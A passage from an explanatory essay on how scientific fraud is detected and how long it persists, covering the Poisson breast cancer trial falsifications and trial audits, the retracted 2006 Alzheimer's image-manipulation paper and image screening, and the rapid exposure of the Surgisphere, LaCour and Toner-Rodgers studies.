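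Poisson admitted the falsifications in a letter on 8 February 1991. Fisher told the National Cancer Institute and stopped St. Luc from enrolling patients that month. It therefore took about 13 years for suspicion to first arise, and another eight months to stop enrollment.

GAO's *NIH Extramural Clinical Research* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, attributes part of the delay to the chain of command. The data center that noticed the discrepancy reported to Fisher, who was running the trials. GAO says he took about three months to establish fraud and another five to notify the government. That timing is doubtful, because Cronin was still writing in late December that he saw no evidence of intentional falsification. But Fisher's staff could have reported the discrepancy without waiting for proof. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute avoids this problem by paying data centers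 directly and having them report to its own staff.

### Why the public learned only in 1994

The federal investigation took nearly two years, and officials forbade everyone involved to discuss it during that time. Jules Hallum, who directed the investigating office, said it was short of staff and at one point had no money for travel. The office published its findings in February 1993, in a short press release that also covered 13 other cases. Neither the press release nor a notice in the *Federal Register* that June drew much attention.

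Officials expected Fisher to publish a new analysis without Poisson's patients. Fisher saw no urgency because leaving out the St. Luc data didn't change the conclusions, as he had shown the officials in March 1992. The National Cancer Institute's director, Samuel Broder, later told Congress that his staff had been too deferential to such an eminent scientist. After Broder learned of the fraud in July 1991, Fisher submitted 13 papers that included St. Luc data, and journals published seven of them.

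The *Chicago Tribune* reported the fraud on its front page on 13 March 1994, almost four years after Wright found the two reports. Within three weeks the National Cancer Institute had forced Fisher out. Federal investigators later made no finding of misconduct against him, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *University Times*.

Fisher, Anderson and colleagues finally published the new analysis of the lumpectomy trial, *Reanalysis and results after 12 years of follow-up*, in November 1995. It confirmed the original finding, as the Department of Justice's *U.S. Sues Canadian Hospital for $500,000 for Breast Cancer Research Fraud* (1995) also notes. St. Luc had enrolled 354 women, 16% of the trial's patients, but the Los Angeles Times' *Lumpectomy Effectiveness Reaffirmed by 3 Studies* mentions only about half a dozen falsified cases among them. Nearly two-thirds of the 99 patients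 with false data were in three trials of the drug tamoxifen.

The type of falsification also limited the damage to the results. Patients entered the trial before they were randomly assigned a treatment, so the ineligible women should have been spread across all the groups. Falsifying outcomes would be more dangerous, because it could make one treatment look better. St. Luc did send follow-up reports on two patients who had already died, but the investigators found that treatment and follow-up had generally been sound. Patients still faced some risk, since one woman with a history of heart failure entered a trial of a drug that can damage the heart.

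### How a trial audit works now

Under the National Cancer Institute's current rules, *NCI Guidelines for Auditing Clinical Trials* (2025), auditors review a hospital's regulatory paperwork, its pharmacy and a sample of patient cases. For each patient in the sample, they check consent, eligibility, treatment, response, side effects and general data quality, according to the institute's *Summary of Changes to the CTMB Audit Guidelines* (2025).

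Another cancer trial network, SWOG (2026), audits new member hospitals within 18 months of their first patient and then at least once every three years. It audits more often when a trial may support an application for drug approval. If audits were three years apart and always caught falsification, a falsification that began at a random time would still continue for 18 months on average before an audit caught it.

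The sample is still small. James Doroshow, a National Cancer Institute official, told a National Academies meeting that reviewing 10% of cases is enough and that reviewing more adds no information. That may be true for judging how well a hospital usually keeps its records. But at a hospital with 30 patients, an audit of 10% covers three charts and would probably miss a few altered dates. At St. Luc, a 10% sample would have been 151 charts and would have included about ten falsified cases.

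Auditors rate each part of the review, and a hospital with problems may have to submit a correction plan by a deadline or undergo another audit. NRG Oncology's *Clinical Trials Monitoring Branch Final Report* (2025), an example of the audit report form, has spaces for both. In serious cases, the National Cancer Institute can stop a hospital from enrolling patients or try to recover the funding it provided. Federal officials barred Poisson from receiving US research funds for eight years, and the Food and Drug Administration barred him for life from working with experimental drugs.

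### What audits find

Audits rarely uncover fraud. *The scientific data audit system of the Cancer and Leukemia Group B* describes three rounds of audits in another cancer trial network. In 459 audits covering more than 2,300 patients, auditors found two cases of scientific impropriety. Bruce Chabner of the National Cancer Institute said in 1994 that Poisson was the only major case its site visits had uncovered in ten years.

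This could mean that fraud was rare or that the audits were weak. The Cancer and Leukemia Group B audits covered only about five patients each. At a hospital that falsified 6.6% of its cases, as St. Luc did, five random charts would include a falsified one about 29% of the time. If every dishonest hospital resembled St. Luc, and auditors recognized every falsified chart they saw, two discoveries would imply about seven audits of such hospitals. If auditors recognized only one falsified chart in five, the two discoveries would imply about 31, or nearly 7% of the audits.

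The emergency audits of 1994 give some evidence that fraud really was rare. The National Cancer Institute sent teams to 40 institutions and examined more than 850 records from the lumpectomy trial. If falsification had been as common in those records as it was at St. Luc in that trial, they would have contained about 14 falsified cases. The Cancer Letter (1994) reported in its headline that the audits had found no evidence of fraud.

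But some of the auditors had no experience with breast cancer or clinical trials. At Jewish General Hospital in Montreal, they judged six patients ineligible, but a surgeon there immediately showed them that five were eligible. Auditors who make such mistakes might also miss falsified charts. A better test would be to plant known alterations in a set of charts and count how many the auditors find.

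Small samples can also exaggerate problems. An audit at the University of California, Davis, found possible problems in six of eight charts. At a congressional hearing, Representative John Dingell used this result to claim that three-quarters of the center's 184 patients were ineligible, which nobody had shown.

Audits are also expensive. The US government sued St. Luc for $518,175, about half of what it had paid the hospital to take part. The claim covered the investigation, the audit of all 1,511 patients, the corrections to the studies and collecting data on the 99. Chabner expected the National Cancer Institute to double its audit budget after the scandal, leaving less for research. The statistician Richard Peto objected that stricter rules would make large trials impractical, and smaller trials give less reliable answers.

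Visits can also slow a trial down. GAO describes an Alzheimer's trial with 35 sites and $16.9 million in federal funding. The trial's program officer estimated that the monitors who checked data at the sites delayed data entry by six months, but thought the better quality was worth the delay.

### Checking from the center

Central statistical monitoring could reduce the number of visits. As data arrive, a trial's data center compares each hospital's numbers with those from all the others and flags unusual results. In risk-based monitoring, the trial's organizers use these warnings and other signs of trouble to decide which hospitals to visit.

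Poisson's changed dates might have been detected this way. Suppose other hospitals enrolled 5% of their patients in the last two days before the deadline. At the same rate, St. Luc would have enrolled about 76 of its 1,511 patients in those two days, give or take eight or so. If Poisson's office had moved another 50 dates into those days, the excess would have been far too large to attribute to chance. It might still have had an innocent explanation, such as staff hurrying to enroll patients in time, so someone would have had to check the charts.

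GAO gives examples of both outcomes. One data center questioned a laboratory's results, and investigators found that a technician had reported false ones. Another noticed that two hospitals' data didn't agree, and it turned out that the hospitals classified patients differently.

*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* reviews these techniques and includes a test on real data from a trial with a known fraudulent center. With some settings, the method flagged that center every time and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others. In a trial with 100 hospitals, one of them fraudulent, this would mean visiting about three hospitals instead of 100. Those were among the best results, though, and an organizer starting a new trial wouldn't know which settings to choose. With other settings, the typical false alarm rate was higher, but still below 10%.

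Central checks, like John Carlisle's tests of submitted trials, can miss a careful fabricator. Only a visit can establish whether the patients exist. Auditors can spot unusual hospitals earlier with central checks, but a visit is a better way to find out why they are unusual.

### Whether audits shorten deception

Later cases in the same network show that audits can catch small falsifications. In September 1993 the network's auditors found an apparently altered mammogram date at St. Mary's, another Montreal hospital. Investigators traced the suspected falsifications there to a trial that had begun in April 1992, so they were at most 17 months old when the auditors found the date. In 1996 the network's audits exposed a Chicago data manager who had falsified seven follow-up reports on three patients, according to CancerNetwork's *HHS disciplines data manager*.

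Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The St. Mary's auditors wrote that the altered date "presents a serious problem", but their report stayed in a Pittsburgh file cabinet for six months, until a National Cancer Institute official found it. An older audit form from the institute required auditors to fax their preliminary findings within one working day.

Audits that begin after a warning find more because the auditors know where to look and can justify checking more charts. At St. Luc they produced proof seven months after Wright's discovery, while routine visits had produced none in 13 years. But these audits can't shorten the time to first suspicion, since somebody must already be suspicious. Only routine or random audits that check enough charts can do that.

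Audits may also deter people from falsifying records, in which case a low rate of discovered fraud would be a sign of success. The Cancer and Leukemia Group B report describes better compliance with the trial rules as a more valuable result than the two improprieties its auditors found. Better compliance is weak evidence that audits deter fraud, because a hospital can follow the rules more carefully and still falsify records. The prospect of an eight-chart audit did not deter Poisson.

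A trial network could measure deterrence and detection separately by randomly assigning hospitals to be audited every year or every three years, and later checking a large sample of charts at all of them. If frequent audits deter fraud, the hospitals audited every year should have fewer falsified charts in total. If frequent audits speed up detection, auditors should have found falsification at those hospitals sooner after it began.

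## Altered images: the 2006 Alzheimer's paper

Readers could detect the altered images in a famous 2006 Alzheimer's paper from its published figures, without the hospital charts that auditors needed to find Roger Poisson's false dates. Even so, no one publicly questioned the images for 16 years.

*Nature* published the paper in March 2006. Its first author, Sylvain Lesné, was a young researcher in Karen Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota. Amyloid beta is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The team reported a new form of it, amyloid beta star 56, in mice with a similar condition. When they injected it into young rats, the rats forgot where to find a hidden platform in a maze. By 2022, about 2,300 articles had cited the paper, according to *Blots on a field?*, an investigation for *Science* (Piller, 2022).

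The university has not announced a finding of misconduct over this paper. But Ashe acknowledges that several of its figures contain manipulated images, and *Nature* has retracted it.

### Private doubts

Before Lesné moved to Minnesota, he worked with Denis Vivien, a cell biologist in Caen, France. Vivien told Piller that he had doubted some images Lesné supplied for a joint paper and had asked other students to repeat the experiment, which they failed to do. Lesné denied wrongdoing. Vivien, who lacked "irrefutable proof", withdrew the manuscript and broke off contact. A withdrawn manuscript leaves no public record, so later employers and editors would not have known about this unless somebody told them.

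Other researchers soon had trouble finding the protein. Dennis Selkoe, a prominent Alzheimer's researcher at Harvard, reported in two 2008 papers that he could not detect it in human tissue or fluid. Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ\*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reports that many others failed to replicate the findings, but most never published their attempts. Ashe describes the protein as unstable and "frustratingly elusive". That may be true, but this explanation also gave each laboratory a reason to blame its own technique, as with Jan Hendrik Schön's transistors.

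### How the images were examined

Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, came across Lesné's work by accident. In 2021 an attorney paid him $18,000 to examine research behind an Alzheimer's drug, on behalf of clients who would profit if the drugmaker's shares fell. That December, Schrag searched the website PubPeer for examples that might improve his technique. He found comments about suspicious images in several papers, three of them by Lesné, whom he had never heard of. He then checked Lesné's other papers, without pay, and eventually reached the one in *Nature*.

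The PubPeer comments were anonymous, according to Editage's *Image fabrication controversy in Alzheimer’s research threatens a fundamental hypothesis*. Anonymity is less of a problem for accusations about images than for most others, because anyone can compare two pictures without knowing who first noticed that they match. An editor who receives an unsigned claim that a colleague invented data has little to check.

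Most of the disputed images were Western blots, which show which proteins a sample contains. An electric current drives the proteins through a gel, where smaller ones travel farther, and antibodies then make the proteins visible as dark bands. A thicker or darker band generally means more protein. Someone who copies, erases or moves a band can therefore change the result.

Real bands have irregular edges and specks of random noise, so two bands from different samples should not match in every detail. Splicing, or joining pieces of different images, can leave an abrupt vertical change in the background, as in the STAP gel. A splice is weaker evidence of deception than a copied band, because researchers sometimes cut out irrelevant lanes and join the rest.

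To test whether two sets of bands were copies, Schrag matched their contrast, size and angle, colored one set red and the other green, and overlaid them. Identical areas turned yellow. He then calculated how closely the brightness of the two sets agreed, on a scale where identical images score 1. One pair in the *Nature* paper scored 0.98.

A score of 0.98 doesn't give the odds of a coincidence, because all bands are dark shapes on a pale background and even unrelated ones agree to some extent. *The amyloid Western blot* (2022), a blog post, objected that nobody had validated the method, and cited Ashe's argument that neighboring bands can have similar shapes. Schrag's comparison with visibly different bands, which agreed much less, partly answers this objection. A better test would compare many pairs of neighboring bands on unaltered blots and count how often they score 0.98.

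Investigators can also settle some of these arguments by checking the original files. Publishers often compress images, which removes fine detail and can create false edges. Two different bands may then look identical, or an untouched image may look spliced. Ashe posted parts of some original images to PubPeer, and they lacked the cut marks that Schrag had seen in the published versions, so those marks were probably not signs of tampering. But Schrag and Selkoe thought the originals showed even more clearly that someone had copied bands from nearby areas.

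*Science* asked two independent image analysts, Elisabeth Bik and Jana Christopher, to review Schrag's findings. They warned that some of the marks might be accidental but agreed with his overall conclusions. Schrag and Bik eventually identified more than 20 suspect papers by Lesné. Schrag found no problems in the papers he checked that Ashe had written without Lesné.

### From warning to retraction

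Schrag reported his concerns to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in January 2022. Four months later the agency awarded Lesné a new grant for up to five years. The university began its investigation in June. Schrag had also taken his findings to *Science* because he hoped publicity would speed up the official inquiries. In July, days after *Science* asked about the paper, *Nature* advised readers to be cautious about the paper's results.

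Ashe first defended some of the images and then asked *Nature* to publish a correction. She says the journal refused, leaving retraction as the only option. *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images*, a 2024 report in *Science*, quotes her as accepting "ultimate responsibility" for the manipulated figures, though she said she had not known about the manipulation. She maintains that it did not change the conclusions and that her group has since confirmed them. Donna Wilcock, who edits an Alzheimer's journal, called it "an overstatement" to say the conclusions had been confirmed.

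*Nature* retracted the paper on 24 June 2024, 18 years after publication and 29 months after Schrag's report to the NIH. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites splicing, duplication and use of an eraser tool, and states that the data cannot be verified from the surviving records. Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction, one did not respond, and Lesné disagreed.

The university told *Nature* that it had reviewed two of the images and found no misconduct "pertaining to these figures". Bik asked how manipulating figures could not be misconduct. The university did not explain publicly, but the federal rules require proof of who altered an image and that it was more than an honest mistake. That can be much harder to establish than the alteration itself, especially 16 years later.

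Lesné's resignation from the university took effect in March 2025. By then the university had told journals about problems in four more of his papers and recommended retraction "where appropriate", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer’s researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025). Another retraction came in March 2026, when *Neurobiology of Aging* withdrew a 2011 paper by Lesné, Ashe and others. Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction notice to “Cognitive effects of cell-derived and synthetically-derived Aβ oligomers”*, attribute the retraction to a figure duplicated from the *Nature* paper. Piller had described what seems to be the same duplication in July 2022, 44 months before the journal acted, and anyone could have checked it by comparing the two figures.

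Early suspicion doesn't guarantee a quick retraction either. A week before *Nature* retracted Ashe's paper, it retracted a 2002 stem cell paper from the same university. A journalist had first raised concerns about the stem cell paper in 2006, according to *University of Minnesota retracts pioneering studies in stem cells, Alzheimer's disease* (Olson, 2024). The researchers corrected one image in 2007, Bik found more duplications in 2019, and *Nature* retracted the paper only after the researchers could not find the original images.

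### How much research it misdirected

In his article, Piller presented the paper as a possible reason Alzheimer's research had gone in the wrong direction for years. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, told him that the paper had given an "important boost" to the theory that small clumps of amyloid, called oligomers, cause the disease. Annual NIH funding for studies of amyloid oligomers in Alzheimer's rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021.

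Selkoe and Cummings argue in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers* that the paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the wider amyloid theory. They say researchers knew by 2008 that they couldn't replicate the finding, and that no drug in development targeted this protein specifically. Both men have consulted for companies developing Alzheimer's drugs, so they have an interest in defending the field. But several other researchers told Alzforum much the same. Scientists at Uppsala University, for example, developed the antibody that became the drug lecanemab after studying a mutation they had described in 2001, five years before Lesné's paper.

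The evidence favors Selkoe and Cummings on drug development. Many laboratories were studying other oligomers, so the growth in funding can't be attributed to one paper, and a citation may be only a passing mention. The clearer harm was to the laboratories that looked for the protein and didn't find it, often without knowing that others had failed too.

Selkoe and Cummings also say the field "policed itself" by not confirming the result. If so, it did so mostly in private, as the anesthesia editors did with Yoshitaka Fujii. Selkoe himself cited the *Nature* paper at least 13 times. An outsider or an official deciding on a grant would have had little reason to think specialists had stopped believing the result.

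### Why nobody looked

Thousands of scientists must have seen the altered figures. If each of the 2,300 citing articles had brought a 0.2% chance that someone would notice the copied bands and say so publicly, the chance that nobody would do so would have been 0.998²³⁰⁰, or about 1%. The real chance per citation was therefore probably lower than 0.2%. Researchers read a paper to learn what it found, and no one was responsible for comparing the bands.

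Co-authors provided little safeguard against altered images. Megan Larson, who worked in Lesné's laboratory after 2009, said she and others often ran the experiments, but Lesné prepared all the images for their joint papers. One co-author told Alzforum that altered blots are hard to spot in a PDF without the raw images.

*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) reports inappropriate duplication in 782 of 20,621 papers (3.8%). Bik examined the images by eye, using only ordinary software to adjust the colors. Her two co-authors checked everything she flagged, and a paper counted only if all three agreed.

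In 29% of these papers, the same image appeared twice unchanged, which could easily be an accident. In 46%, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy, and 25% showed signs of alteration, such as copied bands within a blot. The last two kinds are more likely to be deliberate, though the images alone can't prove it. The true rate was probably higher, because Bik could have missed some cases and did not look for images reused from other papers.

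Papers with duplicated images had about as many authors as those without, which suggests that extra co-authors don't add much checking. An author's record was a better predictor of duplication. When Bik and colleagues checked other papers by the same first or last authors, 11.1% had duplications, nearly three times the original rate. Schrag's search was therefore efficient, because it started with a few flagged papers and moved on to the rest of Lesné's work.

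The *Journal of Cell Biology* has checked images before publication since 2002, four years before Lesné's paper appeared. Of the 40 journals Bik and colleagues studied, it had the lowest rate of image duplication, at 0.3%, while the highest was 12.4%. They examined about 320 papers from a typical journal, which would include about 12 problem papers at the average rate and one at 0.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but the checks may not explain all of it, because authors with altered images may have sent them to other journals.

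### Automated screening

Software can now compare a paper's images with one another and with millions of published ones. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) used one such program, Imagetwin, to check 608 articles on brain injury after bleeding around the brain. They judged 243 (40%) problematic, nearly all because of images. More than half of the 243 shared images with other articles, which a person reading one paper at a time would be unlikely to notice.

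The 40% figure doesn't apply to science in general. Aquarius and colleagues became suspicious of this field because hundreds of treatments had apparently worked in animals and none in patients. But nobody had publicly flagged 231 of the 243 articles before, although some were more than ten years old. By July 2025 journals had retracted 19 of the articles and corrected 55, nine of which still had image problems.

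The software also missed some duplications that people found by eye, and its results could change depending on whether someone uploaded a whole PDF or a single high-resolution image. Aquarius and colleagues don't give rates for missed duplications or false alarms.

The American Society for Microbiology tried the same program on accepted manuscripts at its 15 journals for a year. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, report duplications in 248 manuscripts after staff had removed the false alarms. They calculate a rate of 3.9%, which they say matches Bik's, from all 6,416 accepted manuscripts. But they also say they screened only 2,627, and the rate among those would be 9.4%. Most of the duplications were accidents that authors could fix, and the journals withdrew only six acceptances.

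Resolving a problem took staff about 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that screening saves time, but this is true only for problems that somebody would eventually report. If the microbiology journals resemble the field that Aquarius and colleagues studied, most duplications would never be reported, and a journal that didn't screen for them would spend no time on them.

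### Images made by AI

A program that searches for copies may find nothing if an AI model has drawn new bands. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 published images of blots and tumors and asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to reverse the result in each while keeping the same appearance. They typically needed five to ten attempts per image and discarded the failures, as someone committing fraud presumably would.

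They then showed the real and altered images to 24 experienced researchers, who were right 50.5% of the time. On average, the researchers flagged 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the real ones, so their judgments did not help separate the two. The best of three commercial detectors would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image about 79% of the time, which is better than guessing but would still produce many false accusations. The detectors were designed for general images, and the study did not include Imagetwin or other programs made for scientific figures.

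Luo, Tang and colleagues recommend that journals require uncropped original images and check the information stored in each file. This would help catch someone who alters only the published figure, but an AI model that can draw a convincing blot may soon be able to fake the original too. A copy sent directly from the laboratory's imaging machine to an archive would be much harder to fake than a file the author supplies later.

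## Data challenged within weeks or months: Surgisphere, LaCour and an MIT economics paper

Another way to check a claim is to ask the hospital, survey firm or company that supposedly supplied the data. Three times since 2014, outsiders have raised doubts about a prominent study within two months of its release, and a public correction has followed within six months. The studies were about a COVID-19 treatment, door-to-door canvassing and the use of AI in a company's laboratory.

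### Surgisphere's hospitals

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 people hospitalized with COVID-19. Patients given the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine appeared much more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a US company with about five employees, whose founder, Sapan Desai, was a co-author. Within days the World Health Organization halted the hydroxychloroquine part of a global trial, and regulators in Britain, France and elsewhere paused other trials.

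The Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit in Thailand ran one of the paused trials, which had begun enrolling British hospital staff the day before the paper came out. James Watson, a statistician at the unit, discussed his doubts with the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman and readers of Gelman's blog. On 28 May he and at least 145 others sent the journal an open letter.

Watson, Adler and colleagues (2020), in *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel*, listed ten concerns. If the African data were right, hospitals with sophisticated electronic records had treated nearly 25% of the continent's COVID-19 cases and seen 40% of its deaths. The Australian data were impossible, because Surgisphere reported 73 deaths in five hospitals by 21 April, when the whole country had recorded 67 (Tsirtsakis, 2020, *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine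 trial*). Desai answered that Surgisphere had accidentally counted an Asian hospital as Australian. That mistake would not explain the precision of the paper's estimate for Australia, which would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper reported.

The researchers refused to name the hospitals, but StatsChat (2020), a New Zealand statistics blog, pointed out that the Australian data could still be checked, because the country's outbreak was small enough for someone to call the likely hospitals. *Guardian* reporters had the same idea, and Tsirtsakis writes that they found several Australian hospitals that did not work with Surgisphere.

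Desai's three co-authors then arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere cited confidentiality and would not give the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or its audit report (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*). This was a weak excuse, because auditors could have kept the data confidential. A commentator on the paper had already made that point when he urged Surgisphere to accept an audit, but he told Retraction Watch that he got no reply (*A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial*, 2020).

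*The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication. Just over an hour later, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's data. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Retraction*, acknowledged that some of them had not had access to the raw data. Without the database, both groups could say only that nobody was able to verify the data, and neither alleged fabrication.

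Surgisphere's database lasted 51 days, rather than 13, if the count starts with an earlier preprint (a paper that has not yet gone through peer review). Desai and others posted this preprint, about the antiparasitic drug ivermectin, on 14 April. Carlos Chaccour, a researcher in Barcelona, soon noticed that it included three African patients on ventilators by 1 March. He told The Guardian, in *Unreliable data*, that Africa had only two COVID-19 patients then. Several countries still began testing ivermectin because of the preprint, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

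### LaCour's survey

In December 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia. They reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel much warmer toward gay people, and that the effect lasted more than a year. Green had no access to the original data.

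David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and planned to extend it. LaCour had posted his dataset online, so they used it to design their own survey. According to *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), the two were surprised early in 2015 by how little voters' answers changed from one survey to the next and by how many voters had agreed to take part. They set their doubts aside and waited to see whether they could get similar numbers.

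Their pilot study began on 6 May. By 15 May its response rate was well below the 12% that LaCour had reported. Hoping to copy his method, they contacted the survey firm they believed he had used and asked for an employee by name. The firm knew nothing about the project and had never employed anyone of that name. It also could not do much of what the paper described.

Broockman and colleagues went back to the data the same day. LaCour's voters had supposedly rated their feelings toward gay people from 0 to 100. In the first survey, 19% of one group of voters chose exactly 50, as people often do on such scales. In the second survey only 3% did, and the ratings of those who had previously chosen 50 formed a bell curve around it. The first survey's ratings also matched those in a 2012 national survey that LaCour had access to, but differed clearly from six other sets of ratings. Broockman and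 colleagues could imitate his later surveys by taking the 2012 ratings, adding random noise and cutting off anything below 0 or above 100.

The correlations between surveys fit this explanation closely. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of answers agreed perfectly. The second survey had a correlation of 0.972 with the first, and the third had a correlation of 0.959 with the first. If somebody had made each later survey by adding separate noise to the first, the correlation between the second and third should be

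0.972 × 0.959 = 0.932.

It was 0.931 in the data. Real voters who changed their minds after the first survey would often keep their new views, so their later answers should agree with each other more closely than that.

Green suggested further tests and, after reading the report on 17 May, agreed that the paper should be retracted unless LaCour could produce evidence to the contrary. LaCour admitted that he had falsely described parts of the data collection. On 19 May Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so later that month. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, LaCour's lawyer confirmed that payments described in the paper were never made and that its funding statement was false.

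LaCour disputed the rest. According to iMediaEthics' *Mike LaCour responds to Fabrication Claims against Same-Sex Marriage Study*, he argued that the critics had not followed his sampling method and had compared his data with the wrong question in the 2012 survey. If he was right about the question, the match with the national survey would be weaker evidence against him. But that would not explain why so few people chose 50 in the later surveys, or why the survey firm had never heard of him.

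### Toner-Rodgers's laboratory

Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that a large, unnamed US company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, with the best scientists gaining the most.

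Toner-Rodgers released the paper in November 2024, and it was an immediate success. The materials scientist Ben Shindel writes in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, on his blog *The BS Detector*, that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called the work "fantastic" and that David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, was "floored". Both men had mentored Toner-Rodgers. *Nature*, *The Atlantic* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper, and it was cited in testimony to Congress. Toner-Rodgers said on his website that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal, had invited him to revise and resubmit it.

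The first known challenge came on 5 January 2025, when Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Autor and Acemoglu. As Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Elkan knew of only two US materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning. He also wondered why a company with such valuable software would keep it secret. The professors began to investigate and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

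MIT announced on 16 May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT added that the author was no longer at the university and that it had asked the preprint repository arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Citing student privacy laws, MIT did not name Toner-Rodgers or disclose the outcome of its review. It also did not explain what was wrong with the data or say that anyone had invented them.

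The public evidence of fabrication comes from other sources. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. He told other students that the data were real, but admitted faking an agreement to use them. The number of research teams also fell from 421 in an April 2024 draft to 221 in a September draft, which anyone who compared the two could have questioned.

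While MIT's review was confidential, people kept using the paper. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a materials science workshop on 5 March. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the Congressional Research Service published a report citing the paper on 27 March, 81 days after Elkan's email.

### The two delays compared

| | Surgisphere, *Lancet* paper | LaCour | Toner-Rodgers |
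|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 22 May 2020 | 12 December 2014 | Late November 2024 |
| First recorded doubt | By 28 May 2020 | January 2015 | 5 January 2025 |
| Public correction | 4 June 2020 | 19 May 2015 | 16 May 2025 |
| Time to first suspicion | 6 days or less | 3 to 7 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Time from suspicion to action | 1 to 2 weeks | About 4 months | More than 4 months |

These delays run from the date each study became public, but the deception may have begun earlier. Toner-Rodgers first presented his findings at MIT on 4 June 2024, so if they were already false, seven months passed before Elkan's email. LaCour's experiments supposedly took place in 2013 and 2014. The time to first suspicion in his case could be shorter than the table shows, because HuffPost reports that some social scientists noticed the overly regular data as soon as the paper appeared.

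In the LaCour and Toner-Rodgers cases, most of the delay came after the first doubt. Broockman and Kalla spent four months unsure whether their doubts were justified, then needed only four days after the survey firm answered them. At MIT, the professors began checking soon after the warning, but the public waited more than four months for the result.

### Why the delays were short

High stakes explain part of the speed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper based on Surgisphere's data on 1 May, three weeks before *The Lancet* published another. The earlier paper also contained visible errors. MORU notes that its figures for Britain and Turkey exceeded the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in each country. Yet Watson and his colleagues did not write to that journal until 2 June, after they had challenged the *Lancet* paper. Both journals are famous, but the earlier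 paper had found no added risk from common blood pressure drugs, so it gave nobody a reason to stop a trial.

Fame alone doesn't bring quick scrutiny. The images in the 2006 Alzheimer's paper went unquestioned in public for 16 years.

Access to the data mattered most in LaCour's case. In *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), Broockman told Retraction Watch that "the hero here is open data". He and his colleagues used the posted dataset to build a detailed case in two days. But they had already been studying it for months before the phone call, and critics of Surgisphere and Toner-Rodgers had no dataset. Open data can turn a suspicion into strong evidence, but these cases don't show that a quick challenge requires it.

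All three studies depended on an outside organization that people could identify, even though two of the studies didn't name it. A false claim about a real organization is risky because other people know what that organization does. The details that make the claim impressive, such as 1,018 materials scientists or five Australian hospitals, also narrow down which organizations to call, and a call takes minutes rather than the months a replication may take.

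A denial doesn't prove fabrication, though, because the caller may have reached the wrong office, or the company may have promised not to discuss the project. Suppose the named source of a fabricated study always denies involvement, and the source of a genuine one wrongly denies it 5% of the time. If a researcher already thinks there is a 20% chance of fabrication, a denial raises it to 83%. If an editor calls about a paper chosen at random, and 2% of papers are fabricated, a denial raises the chance to only 29%. A 29% chance would justify asking for contracts and correspondence, but not making an accusation.

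The caller also has to find the contact details independently. In January 2025, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Whoever controlled it could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning. It is not publicly known whether he did, but an adviser who wrote to an address he supplied might have received a false confirmation.

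The critics' independence probably also mattered. Unlike the students who depended on Diederik Stapel, Elkan did not need Toner-Rodgers's data for a paper or his support for a job. MORU did have an interest in restarting its trial, but anyone could check the number of deaths in Australia.

Earlier cases suggest that an identifiable source helps only if someone is willing to contact it. Stapel's colleagues could have called the schools he described, and hospital records contradicted Yoshitaka Fujii's claims for years before anyone examined them. Independent investigators also need an outside source to check. The physicists who tried to repeat Jan Hendrik Schön's experiments were independent and had good reason to look, but no outside supplier could tell them that his measurements had never happened. The short delays therefore probably occurred because people who did not depend on the author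 had a practical reason to check the claim and could compare it with what an outside organization knew.

### The cases that nobody caught

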